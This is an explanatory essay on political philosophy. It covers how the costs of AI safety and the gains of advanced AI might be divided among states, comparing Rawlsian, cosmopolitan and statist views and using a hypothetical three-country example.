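# Principles for dividing the costs of AI safety and the benefits of advanced AI among states

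## What is to be divided, and the terms of the debate

Principles for dividing the costs of artificial intelligence (AI) safety and the benefits of advanced AI among states belong to international distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy concerned with what countries, or people in different countries, owe one another economically. The field is about fifty years old and developed around questions of world poverty and trade. It has only recently been applied to AI. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, observes that debates about governing AI usually concern how to gain its benefits while limiting its risks, and less often who will win and lose.

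The question of how to divide costs and benefits arises because AI development, its dangers and its gains are spread differently across the world. A few countries host the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, but a serious accident or misuse could harm people in any country. The gains go mostly to those who already have money, electricity and an internet connection.

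### Who builds frontier AI

The United States and China are far ahead of the other developer states, meaning states that host companies developing advanced AI. The United States also has a wide lead over China. According to estimates in *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself.

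Ownership is even more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5% then, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

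Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, and cost an estimated $6.4bn. It had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger should reach the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s by early 2028, but the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

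Counts of models look less lopsided. For 2025, *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. The chapter's web summary gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China. The list includes many models that are not at the frontier, because a model can count as notable for its citations or historical interest. Companies produced over 90% of these models, so a government that promises to share AI with other countries is mostly promising to tax, buy from or regulate firms it does not own. A place can also be indispensable to frontier AI without building the models, as Taiwan is because one company there, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

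*Silicon Sovereigns* notes that more than two billion people have no internet connection and 750 million lack stable electricity. It also cites a United Nations count of participation in the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven rich countries of the G7 take part in all of them, while more than a hundred states take part in none.

### Costs, remaining risk and benefits

States could divide three different things among themselves. One is safety costs, which include direct spending on making AI safe, such as research, testing and monitoring, and also the gains that people lose when someone delays or withholds a system for safety reasons. These lost gains are easy to overlook because nobody is billed for them. For example, a clinic that gets a good diagnostic system two years late for safety reasons loses two years of its benefits.

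Some risk remains even after safety work, and a country without AI chips may bear as much of it as a developer state does. Governments cannot redistribute this risk as they can money, but they can share the decision about how much risk to run and the duty to compensate if something goes wrong.

The benefits of advanced AI are the use of it, the income from it, and the capacity to build it. A country can have one of these without the others. If its people all use a foreign chatbot, it may still receive almost none of the profit, and it will depend on the foreign company's goodwill until it can build a substitute.

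A principle for dividing one of these items does not carry over to the others. For example, one could consistently hold that developer states must pay for all the safety work and may keep all the profits. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, the philosophers Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, not just to have a chance to benefit. They distinguish this from two other claims they find plausible, that people have a right to a say in how such technology is governed and that someone ought to control its risks.

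### Four questions about distributive justice

Distributive justice concerns who should have which share of benefits and burdens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* points out that no society can avoid the subject, because laws on tax, industry or health all change people's shares, and a decision to leave those laws as they are is also a decision about shares. Similarly, if states reach no agreement on AI, the owners of chips and models keep most of the income while everyone bears the risk, and that division needs a defence as much as any treaty does.

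A duty of justice differs from a duty of charity in that someone has a right to what it requires. Ronzoni and Valentini's *Global Justice and the Role of the State* expresses claims of justice as a formula in which a right-holder is entitled to certain objects, against a certain duty-bearer, on certain grounds. *On Global Justice*, a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece on a book by the philosopher Mathias Risse, notes that people ordinarily take these claims to be very stringent. A rich state that gives AI tools to a poor one out of kindness may stop when its budget tightens, but a tight budget is a much weaker excuse if it owes the tools.

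Disputes about what one country owes another tend to run four questions together:

- Among whom does the principle hold? It might be fellow citizens, the members of a trade agreement, or everyone alive.
- What gives rise to it? Philosophers call this the ground of justice. Shared laws, economic cooperation and common humanity are the usual candidates.
- What good does it measure? Money is the common choice, though an imperfect one. Others are welfare, opportunities, and what the American philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, a list that includes rights, offices and the social bases of self-respect as well as income.
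- How much does it demand? A principle may ask for a decent minimum, for limits on inequality, or for strict equality. It may also stop at some point, as Rawls's duty to assist struggling societies does, or apply for as long as people live under the same institutions.

Answering one of these questions leaves the others largely open. Someone can think that duties of justice extend to every human being and still hold that they require only a minimum. Risse recognises five grounds of justice, including common humanity and subjection to the global trading system, but holds that only shared membership in a state calls for anything like equality of income. Two people who agree on everything except the measure can still disagree about whether free access to a good AI model is enough to meet a rich country's duties to a poor one.

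### States as claimants and as stand-ins

Ronzoni and Valentini's formula includes a right-holder, and it matters whether that is a state or a person. They distinguish two ways of thinking about the state. It can be a set of institutions, the rules and offices through which people deal with one another, or a collective agent, which makes decisions, acts on them and can respond to moral reasons. A market is an institution too, but it has no central decision-maker, so nobody can sensibly hold it to a promise. Many states do have one, so they can be treated as bearers of duties and perhaps of rights.

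A theory will compare states if states are claimants in their own right, and the people behind them if states only represent those people. In the second case, a payment to a government does not meet anyone's claim if it never reaches the people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) calls the first inquiry international justice and the second global justice, and describes advantages of both. International law already assigns tasks to states, so a theory about states makes it fairly clear who must do what. A theory about individuals can include other agents with duties of their own, which for AI would include the companies.

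The choice between counting states and counting people also changes how much each population receives. Suppose three states with equal populations each receive a third of a fund, and one of them then splits peacefully into two. If every state still gets an equal share, each of the four receives a quarter, and the people of the divided country receive half in total. If shares depend on population, they still receive a third. It is hard to see why redrawing a border should entitle them to more.

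Most writers on both sides of the debate treat individuals as the ultimate concern, so for them a state's claim to a share of AI's gains must rest in the end on what the share does for its population. Rawls, by contrast, built his international theory around political communities, which he called peoples, and applied it to individuals only indirectly.

### The difference principle

The best-known demanding standard comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His difference principle holds that inequalities are just only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* illustrates it with several imaginary economies and the average lifetime incomes they would yield. Two of them are enough to show how it works:

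| Economy | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | 30,000 | 90,000 | 150,000 |
| Steeper | 20,000 | 100,000 | 500,000 |

Under this principle, the flatter economy is better because its poorest group gets 30,000 rather than 20,000. This holds even though the other two groups would do better in the steeper economy and, if the groups are of equal size, total income there would be more than twice as high. The principle differs from strict equality because it also ranks the flatter economy above one in which everybody gets exactly 10,000. It ranks whole sets of economic rules by how much the people at the bottom would get, and it allows gaps between them and others if closing those gaps would leave the people at the bottom with less.

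How much inequality the difference principle allows is an empirical question that depends mainly on how much extra work and investment higher rewards produce. If they produced none, the principle would require something close to equality. Rawls also ranked the principle below equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, neither of which a society may trade away for income. Applied to AI within one country, the principle would allow a developer's large profits if every workable way of reducing them left the worst-off citizens poorer.

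Rawls meant the principle for a single society. He expected the principles between states to be much like those of existing international law, with no distributive rule among them. Many readers found this odd, because Rawls had argued that the family or talents a person is born with give no claim to a larger share, and the country of one's birth looks like the same sort of luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) traces the modern debate to that reaction.

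### Statism and cosmopolitanism

Risse (2007), in *The Grounds of Justice*, asks whether some principles of distributive justice hold within states but not across them, and calls this perhaps the central question of contemporary political philosophy. Statism is the view that demanding distributive duties, such as limits on inequality, hold only among members of the same state. Cosmopolitanism, as used here, is the view that the distributive standards used inside a state also apply among all people in the world.

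Both labels can mislead. Many writers use "cosmopolitan" for the simpler view that all human beings have equal moral worth, which most statists also hold. Wiens (2016), in *Cosmopolitanism and Competition*, therefore replaces the usual names with "Extenders" and "Restricters", and describes much of the dispute as one among people who share the same basic moral commitment. A Restricter in his sense denies only that principles limiting inequality between persons apply worldwide. A Restricter can still accept a worldwide minimum, and even some kind of rough equality among states.

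The publisher's summary of *On Global Justice* (Risse 2012) gives a harsher picture of statism, in which foreigners can expect only charity. This is close to the position of Thomas Nagel, who thinks that justice stops at the border, though he accepts a humanitarian duty to keep people from starving. It does not fit statists who recognise some duties of justice to foreigners and deny only that these include equality. The current dispute is over how far egalitarian principles reach, and much of the literature now falls between the two poles, recognising some duties of justice across borders and stronger ones at home.

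The choice of institutions is a separate question. A cosmopolitan may want to rely mainly on states, since they can tax and enforce, while a statist may want stronger international bodies because states cope badly alone. We can therefore infer little from a proposal for a world AI agency about how its supporters would share the proceeds.

### An example with three countries

To compare what these views would require, we can apply them all to the same numbers for a hypothetical world of three countries. The yearly incomes below exclude gains from AI, which come on top of these amounts.

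| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 100 million | 100 million | 100 million |
| Income | $8,000bn | $4,000bn | $200bn |
| Income per head | $80,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 |
| AI gains | $800bn | $180bn | $20bn |
| AI gains per head | $8,000 | $1,800 | $200 |
| Share of frontier computing | 90% | 10% | 0% |

A and B are developer states and C is not. The numbers are invented, but the ratio of A's computing to B's is roughly that of the United States to China. Because the populations are equal, an equal division among states is also an equal division among people, which avoids the puzzle about splitting countries. The figures per head are averages, and each country has rich and poor people.

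The choice of how to measure inequality matters even before anyone pays any costs. AI raises incomes by 10% in both A and C, so the average person in A is still 40 times as rich as the average person in C, but the gap between them grows from $78,000 to $85,800. Inequality between A and C is therefore unchanged if measured as a ratio and greater if measured as an absolute gap.

The three countries now also run a joint safety programme, which costs $60bn a year in direct spending, leaving aside any gains lost through delay. This is a modest 6% of their combined AI gains and about 0.5% of their combined income. An equal split, the most obvious one, would cost each country $20bn, or $200 per person. A would pay 2.5% of its AI gains and B about 11%. C would pay all of its gains, equal to a tenth of its other income, to make safe a technology that runs entirely on other countries' chips.

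## Minimum standards between states: assistance, peace and basic rights

Some theorists reject any limits on inequality between countries but still hold that rich states have definite duties to poor ones. They could therefore object to an equal split of the $60bn safety programme. Rawls thought well-run societies must help struggling ones until they can govern themselves decently. Steven Ratner, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants international law to promote peace without harming basic rights.

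### What representatives of peoples would choose

Rawls defended his domestic principles with a thought experiment, the original position. In it, representatives choose the basic rules of a society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing the class, talents or beliefs of the people they represent. Because this prevents them from favouring anyone in particular, Rawls considered the rules they would choose fair.

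Rawls's *The Law of Peoples* (1999) repeats the experiment with representatives of whole peoples. They do not know the size of their people's territory or population, how strong their people is, what natural resources it has or how developed its economy is. They do know that conditions at home are good enough for constitutional democracy.

A people, in Rawls's sense, limits its aims to what other peoples could reasonably accept, whereas a state, as power politics describes it, pursues power, prestige and wealth regardless of the effect on others. His principles therefore describe what A would owe if it were willing to deal fairly, and don't predict what it would pay. He calls a society well-ordered if it is liberal or at least "decent", meaning that it respects human rights and consults its members even if it is not a democracy.

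The representatives would, he argues, accept eight principles:

1. Peoples are free and independent, and other peoples must respect this.
2. They keep their treaties.
3. They are equal parties to the agreements that bind them.
4. They do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. They may fight in self-defence but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. They honour human rights.
7. They observe limits on how they fight.
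8. They assist peoples whose unfavourable conditions keep them from having a just or decent government.

Most of this is familiar international law, but the eighth principle goes further. Kamminga observes that it seems to require rich countries to support poor ones far more generously than they do now.

The list includes nothing like the difference principle, partly because of how Rawls sets up the choice. His domestic representatives compare rival principles, but the representatives of peoples consider only the traditional ones, see no reason to depart from them and argue about how to interpret them. Nobody proposes an egalitarian principle, so its absence from the list proves little.

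Rawls also has a substantive reason, which is that the representatives know their people has enough to be well-ordered. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they need no more than that. Citizens want more income because money serves almost any plan of life, but a liberal people, as Rawls describes it, has no plan of life. It wants independence, security, free institutions, the respect of other peoples and the well-being of its citizens. The last of these is a problem for the argument, because a representative who took it seriously might well want some insurance against turning out to represent C.

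### Assistance with a stopping point

Rawls calls a society burdened if it is not aggressive but lacks the political traditions, the skills and often the material and technological resources needed to be well-ordered. Well-ordered peoples have a duty of assistance towards it. The duty is to help the society become able to run its own affairs reasonably, and it ends once the society can do so, even if it is still relatively poor. Rawls models this on saving within one country, where a generation must save until just institutions are secure, after which saving is optional.

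Rawls defends the cut-off with an example of two liberal or decent countries that have the same wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers "a more pastoral and leisurely society". Some decades later, the first is twice as rich. An egalitarian principle without a cut-off would tax the first country to pay the second for as long as the gap lasted. Rawls finds this unacceptable because both peoples decided freely. He gives a parallel case in which the gap comes from different rates of population growth.

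His verdict is hard to resist, but he built the case so that choice explains the whole gap. An egalitarian can accept the verdict and still object to gaps that nobody chose. He also treats a people as a single chooser over several decades, although many citizens of the poorer country were born after the decision. In AI, the case fits a rich country that could have built data centres but voted against them, and it does not fit C. Most developing countries have no realistic prospect of building frontier models soon, according to a World Bank report that Rediff's *World Bank* (2026) summarises.

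### What A and B would owe C

Suppose C needs $30bn a year for ten years to build and run decent courts, schools, clinics and a tax office. That is 15% of C's ordinary income, or $300 per person. It is 0.25% of A and B's combined ordinary income and about 3% of their combined AI gains. Rawls gives no formula for dividing the bill between them. If they split it in proportion to ordinary income, A would pay $20bn a year and B $10bn. If they split it in proportion to AI gains, A would pay about $24.5bn and B about $5.5bn.

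During those ten years the duty of assistance also rules out splitting safety costs equally, because it would make no sense to give C $30bn for its institutions and then charge it $20bn for making A's and B's technology safe.

The payments stop in year eleven. If incomes in both A and C, including AI gains, have doubled by then, the gap per head has grown from $85,800 to $171,600, and under Rawls's view A owes nothing for that. Suppose A could now give C another $10bn a year, worth $100 to each of C's people, without making its own institutions any less just. Rawls says plainly that his view favours neither making nor withholding such a transfer once both societies are just. This is the main disagreement between him and the cosmopolitans.

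Rawls thought that assistance often requires money, but that money alone does not repair bad institutions. He put more weight on advice and on insisting on human rights, especially women's. His example is the Indian state of Kerala, where birth rates fell below China's without coercion after women gained education, property and a part in politics.

AI makes it cheaper to send expertise abroad. In globaldevpod's *Can AI do in a decade what might otherwise take a century?*, the World Bank report's director, Gaurav Nayyar, argues that AI can help where there are too few doctors, farm advisers and skilled officials. The Tribune's *Developing nations should adapt AI locally, avoid costly systems built from scratch* gives examples from the same report:

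- In Kenya, the judiciary used a predictive algorithm to allocate more than 10,000 cases a year among over 1,500 mediators, which helped to reduce a backlog.
- In Bangladesh, AI-generated medical imaging raised the number of patients whom clinics screened each day for a complication of diabetes by 39.5%.
- In India, AI-supported weather forecasts reached more than 30 million farmers.

The Kenyan system fits Rawls's duty of assistance best, because working courts are part of what makes a society well-ordered. The Indian forecasts fit less well if they only raise the incomes of farmers who already live under a decent government.

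None of these uses requires giving C a frontier model. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends "small AI", low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones. Money is still necessary because software needs power and a connection. Nearly a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity and more than two thirds have no stable internet, according to Realtid's *Världsbanken*, a Swedish article on the report.

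The cut-off is harder to apply to software than to buildings, because a case-allocation system may stop working when its subscription lapses, while a courthouse remains standing after the donor leaves. Rawls wanted assistance to leave a society able to decide its own future, so C has not reached the target if its courts would fail as soon as A stopped supplying the software for free. By year ten, C would need the staff and budget to maintain or replace it.

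Scholars also disagree about how high the target should be. *Global justice without end?* (2005), an article in *Metaphilosophy*, agrees with Rawls that the duty to assist should have an end. But Rawls lets assistance stop once people's right to subsistence is secure, and the article argues that it should continue until they have an adequate standard of living. *Duties to Burdened Societies*, a Durham thesis, accepts Rawls's general framework but argues that the duty is more demanding than its supporters assume. The $30bn could therefore grow a good deal without anyone adopting an egalitarian principle. It could also grow if criminals use AI to forge documents and break into government computers, because a decent tax office would then cost more to run in ten years than it does now.

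### Does a country's wealth depend on its political culture?

Rawls can let assistance end so early partly because he believes that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture: its institutions, its civic virtues, the industriousness of its members and the traditions behind all these. He notes that Japan did well with few natural resources, while Argentina had serious difficulties despite having many. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's study of four famines between 1943 and 1974, in which the main problem was governments' failure to distribute the available food. He conjectures that almost every society has enough resources to become well-ordered if it is governed sensibly. If he is right, a society that stays poor after reaching the target does so mostly because of its own decisions.

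These examples show that farmland and oil are not decisive, but they do not rule out another outside cause, the state of the world economy in which a country sells its goods. In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) recall that half a century ago advisers told South Korea that its comparative advantage was growing rice. It industrialised instead and grew rich. This supports Rawls to the extent that Korean decisions mattered. But the strategy, which much of East Asia followed, also depended on foreign customers for goods made with cheap labour, and Korinek and Stiglitz fear that AI may take those customers away.

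They argue that a technical advance lets an economy produce more but need not raise everyone's pay. Wages fall if firms now want fewer workers at the old wage. A government can tax those who gain and compensate those who lose within its own country, but nobody has the power to do this across borders. If AI saves labour and raw materials, countries that depend on selling cheap labour and raw materials will get fewer imports for their exports, and some may become poorer in absolute terms. AI also tends to favour a few very large firms in a few countries.

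In the most extreme case Korinek and Stiglitz describe, a crowded country with little farmland exports cheap manufactured goods and buys its food abroad. A new technology then makes the same goods more cheaply, and wages fall below what workers need to live on. A better political culture would not have saved the country's export trade. Korinek and Stiglitz stress how uncertain this is, but argue that even a 10% chance of large labour-saving innovation would deserve attention.

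Rawls's conclusion needs only the premise that a well-governed society can earn enough to stay well-ordered, so he could drop the stronger claim that wealth depends mainly on political culture. The case of the crowded country would refute even the weaker premise, but somewhat worse terms of trade would not.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) press release *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) warns that AI could widen inequality between countries. Arise News' *UN Report Warns AI May Widen Gap Between Developed and Developing Countries* reports that Philip Schellekens, UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, contrasted this with 50 years of convergence. According to UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, two in three people use AI tools in some rich economies, compared with about 5% in many low-income countries. According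 to World Bank figures for April 2025 cited by Rediff, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 4.7% in lower-middle-income and 0.7% in low-income countries.

The World Bank is much more hopeful. It estimates that generative AI could automate about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries, against 14.2% in rich ones. It could also meaningfully raise productivity in another 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). AI is also spreading unusually fast. The steam engine took around 80 years to reach the developing world and the internet took 20, while middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports the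 Bank's view that developing countries could achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, but only if their governments quickly close gaps in electricity, connectivity, skills and institutional quality.

Neither set of figures tests the warning directly. The 4.5% counts jobs that generative AI could take over inside poorer countries. Korinek and Stiglitz worry about machines in rich countries making goods that those countries used to import. A Bangladeshi garment worker could lose a job that way even if no chatbot could do it. Low use of ChatGPT is evidence about who benefits first, but only weak evidence about trade. Export orders and factory relocations would be better evidence. The warning is a serious possibility that nobody has yet confirmed. The World Bank's conditions give Rawls some support because they include good institutions, but they also include power lines and internet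 cables, which a well-governed country may be unable to afford.

### When a lead in AI spoils fair dealing

Rawls thinks some inequality between peoples is unjust. *The Law of Peoples* applies three objections to inequality within a country to inequality between countries. The first is that inequality can go with hardship among the poor, which assistance should end. The second is that it can make some people feel inferior, but Rawls thinks citizens of a decently governed country have no good reason to feel this because a neighbour is richer. The third is that it can make politics unfair, which is a problem between countries as well as within them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a gap so deep that some peoples could no longer negotiate treaties as equals, or that others were tempted to interfere in their affairs. It adds that Rawls would expect this to be rare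 among well-ordered peoples, because even the poor ones would have fairly strong institutions.

His account of trade contains a similar limit. The representatives agree to free and competitive markets on the assumption that large, rich economies will not monopolise a market or form a cartel. Without fair background conditions, he writes, unjustified inequalities will gradually develop. Peoples must correct any unjustified effects on distribution caused by the organisations they set up for trade or lending.

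A large lead in AI could break these conditions. Suppose C's courts, clinics and tax office all run on models from A, and A's government wants C's vote on a treaty. C has decent institutions and, on paper, an equal vote, but it can't risk offending its supplier. C's independence depends on whether it can refuse A's terms and get the service elsewhere, not on the difference in wealth. A could be 40 times as rich as C without controlling anything C needs.

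B's 10% of computing may therefore be worth more to C than a cash transfer, if C can move its records and software from one supplier to the other. The Tribune reports that the World Bank recommends interoperable systems for a similar reason, to limit dependence on American and Chinese companies. Korinek and Stiglitz want competition policy above the national level because, they argue, authorities in the digital giants' home countries lack the incentives to keep markets competitive for everyone else.

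By Rawls's own standard, then, a lead that leaves other states unable to say no is unjust. The standard supports remedies such as open standards, guaranteed supply and competition rules. These are still due in year eleven and in year fifty, so the claim that A owes C nothing by then is true only of assistance. A lead that gave A military dominance over both B and C would be much harder to remedy, because no technical standard would restore their ability to refuse.

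### Pogge's and Tan's objections

The philosopher Thomas Pogge has criticized Rawls on these points since the 1990s. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, he objects that members of different peoples have very unequal influence on the international decisions that shape their lives, and that equally talented people have very unequal chances of a good education and career depending on where they were born. He also objects that the world's inequalities do not benefit its worst-off people as much as they could. This last objection amounts to applying the difference principle globally.

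Rawls can accept much of the complaint about influence, since he wants peoples to deal with one another as equals. He can accept only part of the complaint about careers, because he would help C build decent schools but would not try to give a child there the same prospects as a child in A. He also suggests that his view and Pogge's may differ little in practice, because an egalitarian principle with a target and a cut-off could have much the same effect as the duty of assistance.

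Pogge (2004), in *“Assisting” the global poor*, attacks the idea of assistance itself. He argues that citizens of rich countries make a serious and damaging error when they treat the issue as how much to give away. In his view, rich countries uphold international rules that help to keep others poor, so their first duty is to stop doing harm. In the example, if A used its bargaining power to write rules on patents and data that kept C's costs high, part of the $30bn would be compensation. Rawls allows for this by requiring peoples to correct unfair effects of trade, but he says very little about it and a great deal about political culture.

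In *The Boundaries of Justice*, Risse replies to Rawls's critics that existing practice falls shamefully short of the duty of assistance, and that the duty has a real chance of persuading policy-makers. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the duty trivial, but it does not answer Pogge's question of how much of the problem rich countries have caused.

The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan objects to Rawls's respect for decent but undemocratic peoples. A liberal society tolerates citizens with illiberal beliefs, and Tan argues that Rawls wrongly extends this tolerance to illiberal political systems. The objection also weakens the example of the two countries. If a small elite chose the pastoral life, the farmers who stayed poor as a result did not choose it, and it is odd to tell them that a transfer would disrespect their decision. Similarly, if C's rulers spend its money on a showpiece data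 centre instead of schools, the children who miss school had no say in that choice.

In Rawls's defence, he is writing rules for the foreign policy of liberal peoples. He does not claim that undemocratic societies are beyond criticism, and he requires them to respect human rights, including a material minimum. This defence explains why A should not pressure C's government, but A could often help C's poor without doing so, so it does not explain why A should owe them nothing above the minimum.

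### Ratner's thin justice

Ratner (2015), in *Introducing The Thin Justice of International Law*, starts from the rules that states already have and asks whether they are just. His standard has two "pillars". The first is peace, defined as the absence of armed conflict between or within states. The second is basic human rights, meaning rights that states generally recognise and that protect people from the gravest threats. He calls this justice thin because it is less demanding than the justice we expect of a state's own laws.

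The test begins with a rule's effect on peace. A rule that advances peace is presumptively just, but if it interferes with basic rights, one looks for an alternative that respects those rights and disturbs the peace as little as possible. A rule that undermines peace is presumptively unjust and can be justified only if it is needed to secure human rights. Some rules, such as those on trade, have no obvious effect on peace, so the test for them is mainly whether they respect basic rights.

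A treaty that lets inspectors into large data centres advances peace if it makes A and B less afraid of a surprise from each other, and it passes the rights test as long as inspectors do not go through private data. Who earns the profits is irrelevant. The equal split of safety costs is less certain to pass, because the result depends on how C's government can find its $20bn. If it has to close clinics, the rule interferes with basic rights and fails, but the rule passes if the government can find the money by cutting senior officials' salaries.

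Thin justice requires less than Rawls's view in one way. A rule must not interfere with basic rights, but it need not advance them, so the test would not by itself require A and B to pay C $30bn a year. Ratner leaves advancing those rights to human rights law and to what states do outside the law. He also concedes that his two pillars are poorly suited to judging environmental law. This may limit their use for AI safety, since an AI accident, like pollution, could harm people across a border without any war.

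Reviewers found the standard too thin. In *The Thin Justice of International Law*, a review of Ratner's book, Pavel would also ask whether a rule came from a fair procedure, whether it brings benefits that nothing else could, whether it achieves its purpose and whether anyone can hold the decision-makers to account. Her example is the United Nations Security Council, which she thinks passes Ratner's two tests but fails all four of hers. That overstates the contrast, because Ratner finds the unrestricted veto unjust where it blocks a response to atrocities. Her point about procedure is still a strong one for AI, because a treaty from the main international efforts to govern AI could pass both of Ratner's tests even though more than a hundred states had no say in it.

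In *Reflections on The Thin Justice of International Law* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2015), David Lefkowitz argues that peace is a separate value from justice. Justice, in his view, means giving people their due, and peace sometimes justifies giving them less. Ratner replies in *Response to Critics of The Thin Justice of International Law* that what people are due can depend on what would happen if they got it. The two would often recommend the same rule but describe it differently to the people who lose by it. Suppose a treaty kept advanced AI out of C because A and B might otherwise fight over influence there. Ratner could tell C's people that the treaty treats them justly, whereas Lefkowitz would tell them that it wrongs them for the sake of peace. Admitting the wrong would give them a better case for compensation.

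*Thick Law, Thin Justice* (Macklem, 2017) raises the objection most relevant to dividing AI's gains. By Macklem's count, Ratner finds only three of the 32 actual and hypothetical rules he examines clearly unjust. Macklem argues that this is partly because Ratner takes the system of sovereign states as fixed. International law assigns each person to a state and each state the resources in its territory, so a child born in Chad is poor partly because of a legal arrangement. Macklem proposes adding a third pillar for human welfare, or adding a right to development to the list of basic rights.

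Ratner replies that his rights pillar already covers the worst effects of unjust distribution, since basic rights include economic ones such as the right to food, and that a further pillar would add little for most rules. He agrees that international law falls far short if judged only by distributive justice. A treaty that left A with its $800bn of AI gains and C with its $20bn would meet the standard of thin justice if it kept the peace and deprived nobody in C of a basic right.

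## The argument that only a shared state creates claims to equality

A poor citizen of A may object that her country's laws leave her with too little compared with her richer neighbours. If countries owe one another only minimum standards, a much poorer citizen of C cannot make the same complaint about A. Thomas Nagel, in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), argues that the difference arises because a state forces its members to obey its laws and does so in their name. Nobody governs humanity as a whole in this way, so in his view nobody can claim equality from foreigners.

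### Nagel's argument

Nagel shares Rawls's thought that it is unfair when parents' wealth, sex or inborn talent decides how well people live. But he thinks people can make this complaint only within certain institutions. The argument runs as follows:

1. A state coerces its members. They must obey its laws or face punishment, and most of them cannot realistically leave.
2. It does this in their name. It expects them to uphold the laws as joint authors, even laws they dislike.
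3. They therefore share responsibility for the results, including inequalities that nobody deserves.
4. Each of them can therefore demand a justification, and the state can give one only if it treats them all as equals.
5. No authority of this kind exists worldwide.
6. So demands for equality arise between members of the same state and not between people in different states.

Nagel would apply the second premise to a migrant whom A's border guards turn back. The guards use force against her, but A does not ask her to accept its immigration law as her own. In Nagel's view, A must respect her basic human rights but need not show her that the law gives her interests the same weight as its citizens'.

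Nagel's second argument goes back to the philosopher Thomas Hobbes. *Justice, Authority, and the World Order* (Walton 2009) explains it as a problem of assurance. Fair rules work only if most people follow them, a few defectors can unravel the scheme, and only a sovereign can give everyone enough reason to comply. For instance, A might refuse to share its AI gains with C unless it could be sure that B would share too. But C's people could still have a claim to equality even if it would be hard to secure without a common enforcer, and the lack of an enforcer might be a reason to create one.

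Nagel accepts that some duties hold across borders. There is a humanitarian duty to prevent starvation, and everyone has a claim on everyone else not to be killed or assaulted. These duties do not depend on how people's shares compare, so once C's people are safe from such harms, it makes no difference how much A's people have. Beyond these duties, he thinks governments may bargain in their own citizens' interests. He sees international organisations mostly as the product of such bargains, and he thinks trade alone creates no claim to equality.

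Miklosi (2016), in *Collective responsibility and the scope of justice*, suggests that shared responsibility matters so much to Nagel because he assumes that an inequality can be unjust only if somebody is responsible for it. Suppose millions of people in A switch to a cheap AI translation service, and C's translators lose their work. No single customer did anything wrong, so somebody can be held responsible only if the customers form a group that can itself bear responsibility. Miklosi, drawing on the philosopher Philip Pettit, says that a group can bear responsibility only if it has a central procedure for making and enforcing decisions.

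In a hypothetical case, three regulators must decide whether to halt the training of an AI model. They agree that they should halt training if the model is dangerous and its safeguards are weak.

| | Dangerous? | Weak safeguards? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second regulator | Yes | No | No |
| Third regulator | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

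Although each regulator's answers are consistent, the majority answers taken together are not. To act coherently, the panel needs a fixed procedure, such as voting on the first two questions and letting those answers determine the third. It would then halt the training even though two of its three members oppose halting it. Because this decision is the panel's own and not just the sum of its members' opinions, it makes sense to hold the panel responsible for it. The world market, unlike states, has no such procedure.

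### Blake's argument from autonomy

The philosopher Michael Blake had already reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy* (Blake 2001) holds that a concern with relative shares applies only among people subject to the same coercive state. The argument begins with autonomy, which means having some control over the course of one's own life. Coercion removes options and puts a person under someone else's will, so a state must either justify it or stop. It cannot stop, because nobody could make long-term plans without settled and enforceable law, so it must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces.

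Blake gets from there to equality by pointing out that rules about property, contracts and compensation for injury largely decide who ends up with what. Suppose A gives an AI company exclusive rights to its model and imprisons anyone who copies it. A poor citizen of A can ask why she should put up with a rule that makes the company's owners rich. Blake thinks the state must be able to give her an answer she could not reasonably reject, and that it cannot do this if it ignores how little she has compared with others.

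Blake thinks the moral problem is the loss of freedom, while Nagel thinks it is that the state makes people answerable for rules it has forced on them. They can therefore disagree about whether a dictator's subjects have a claim to equality. On Blake's view they have one simply because the dictator coerces them, but on Nagel's view it also matters whether the dictator claims to rule in their name.

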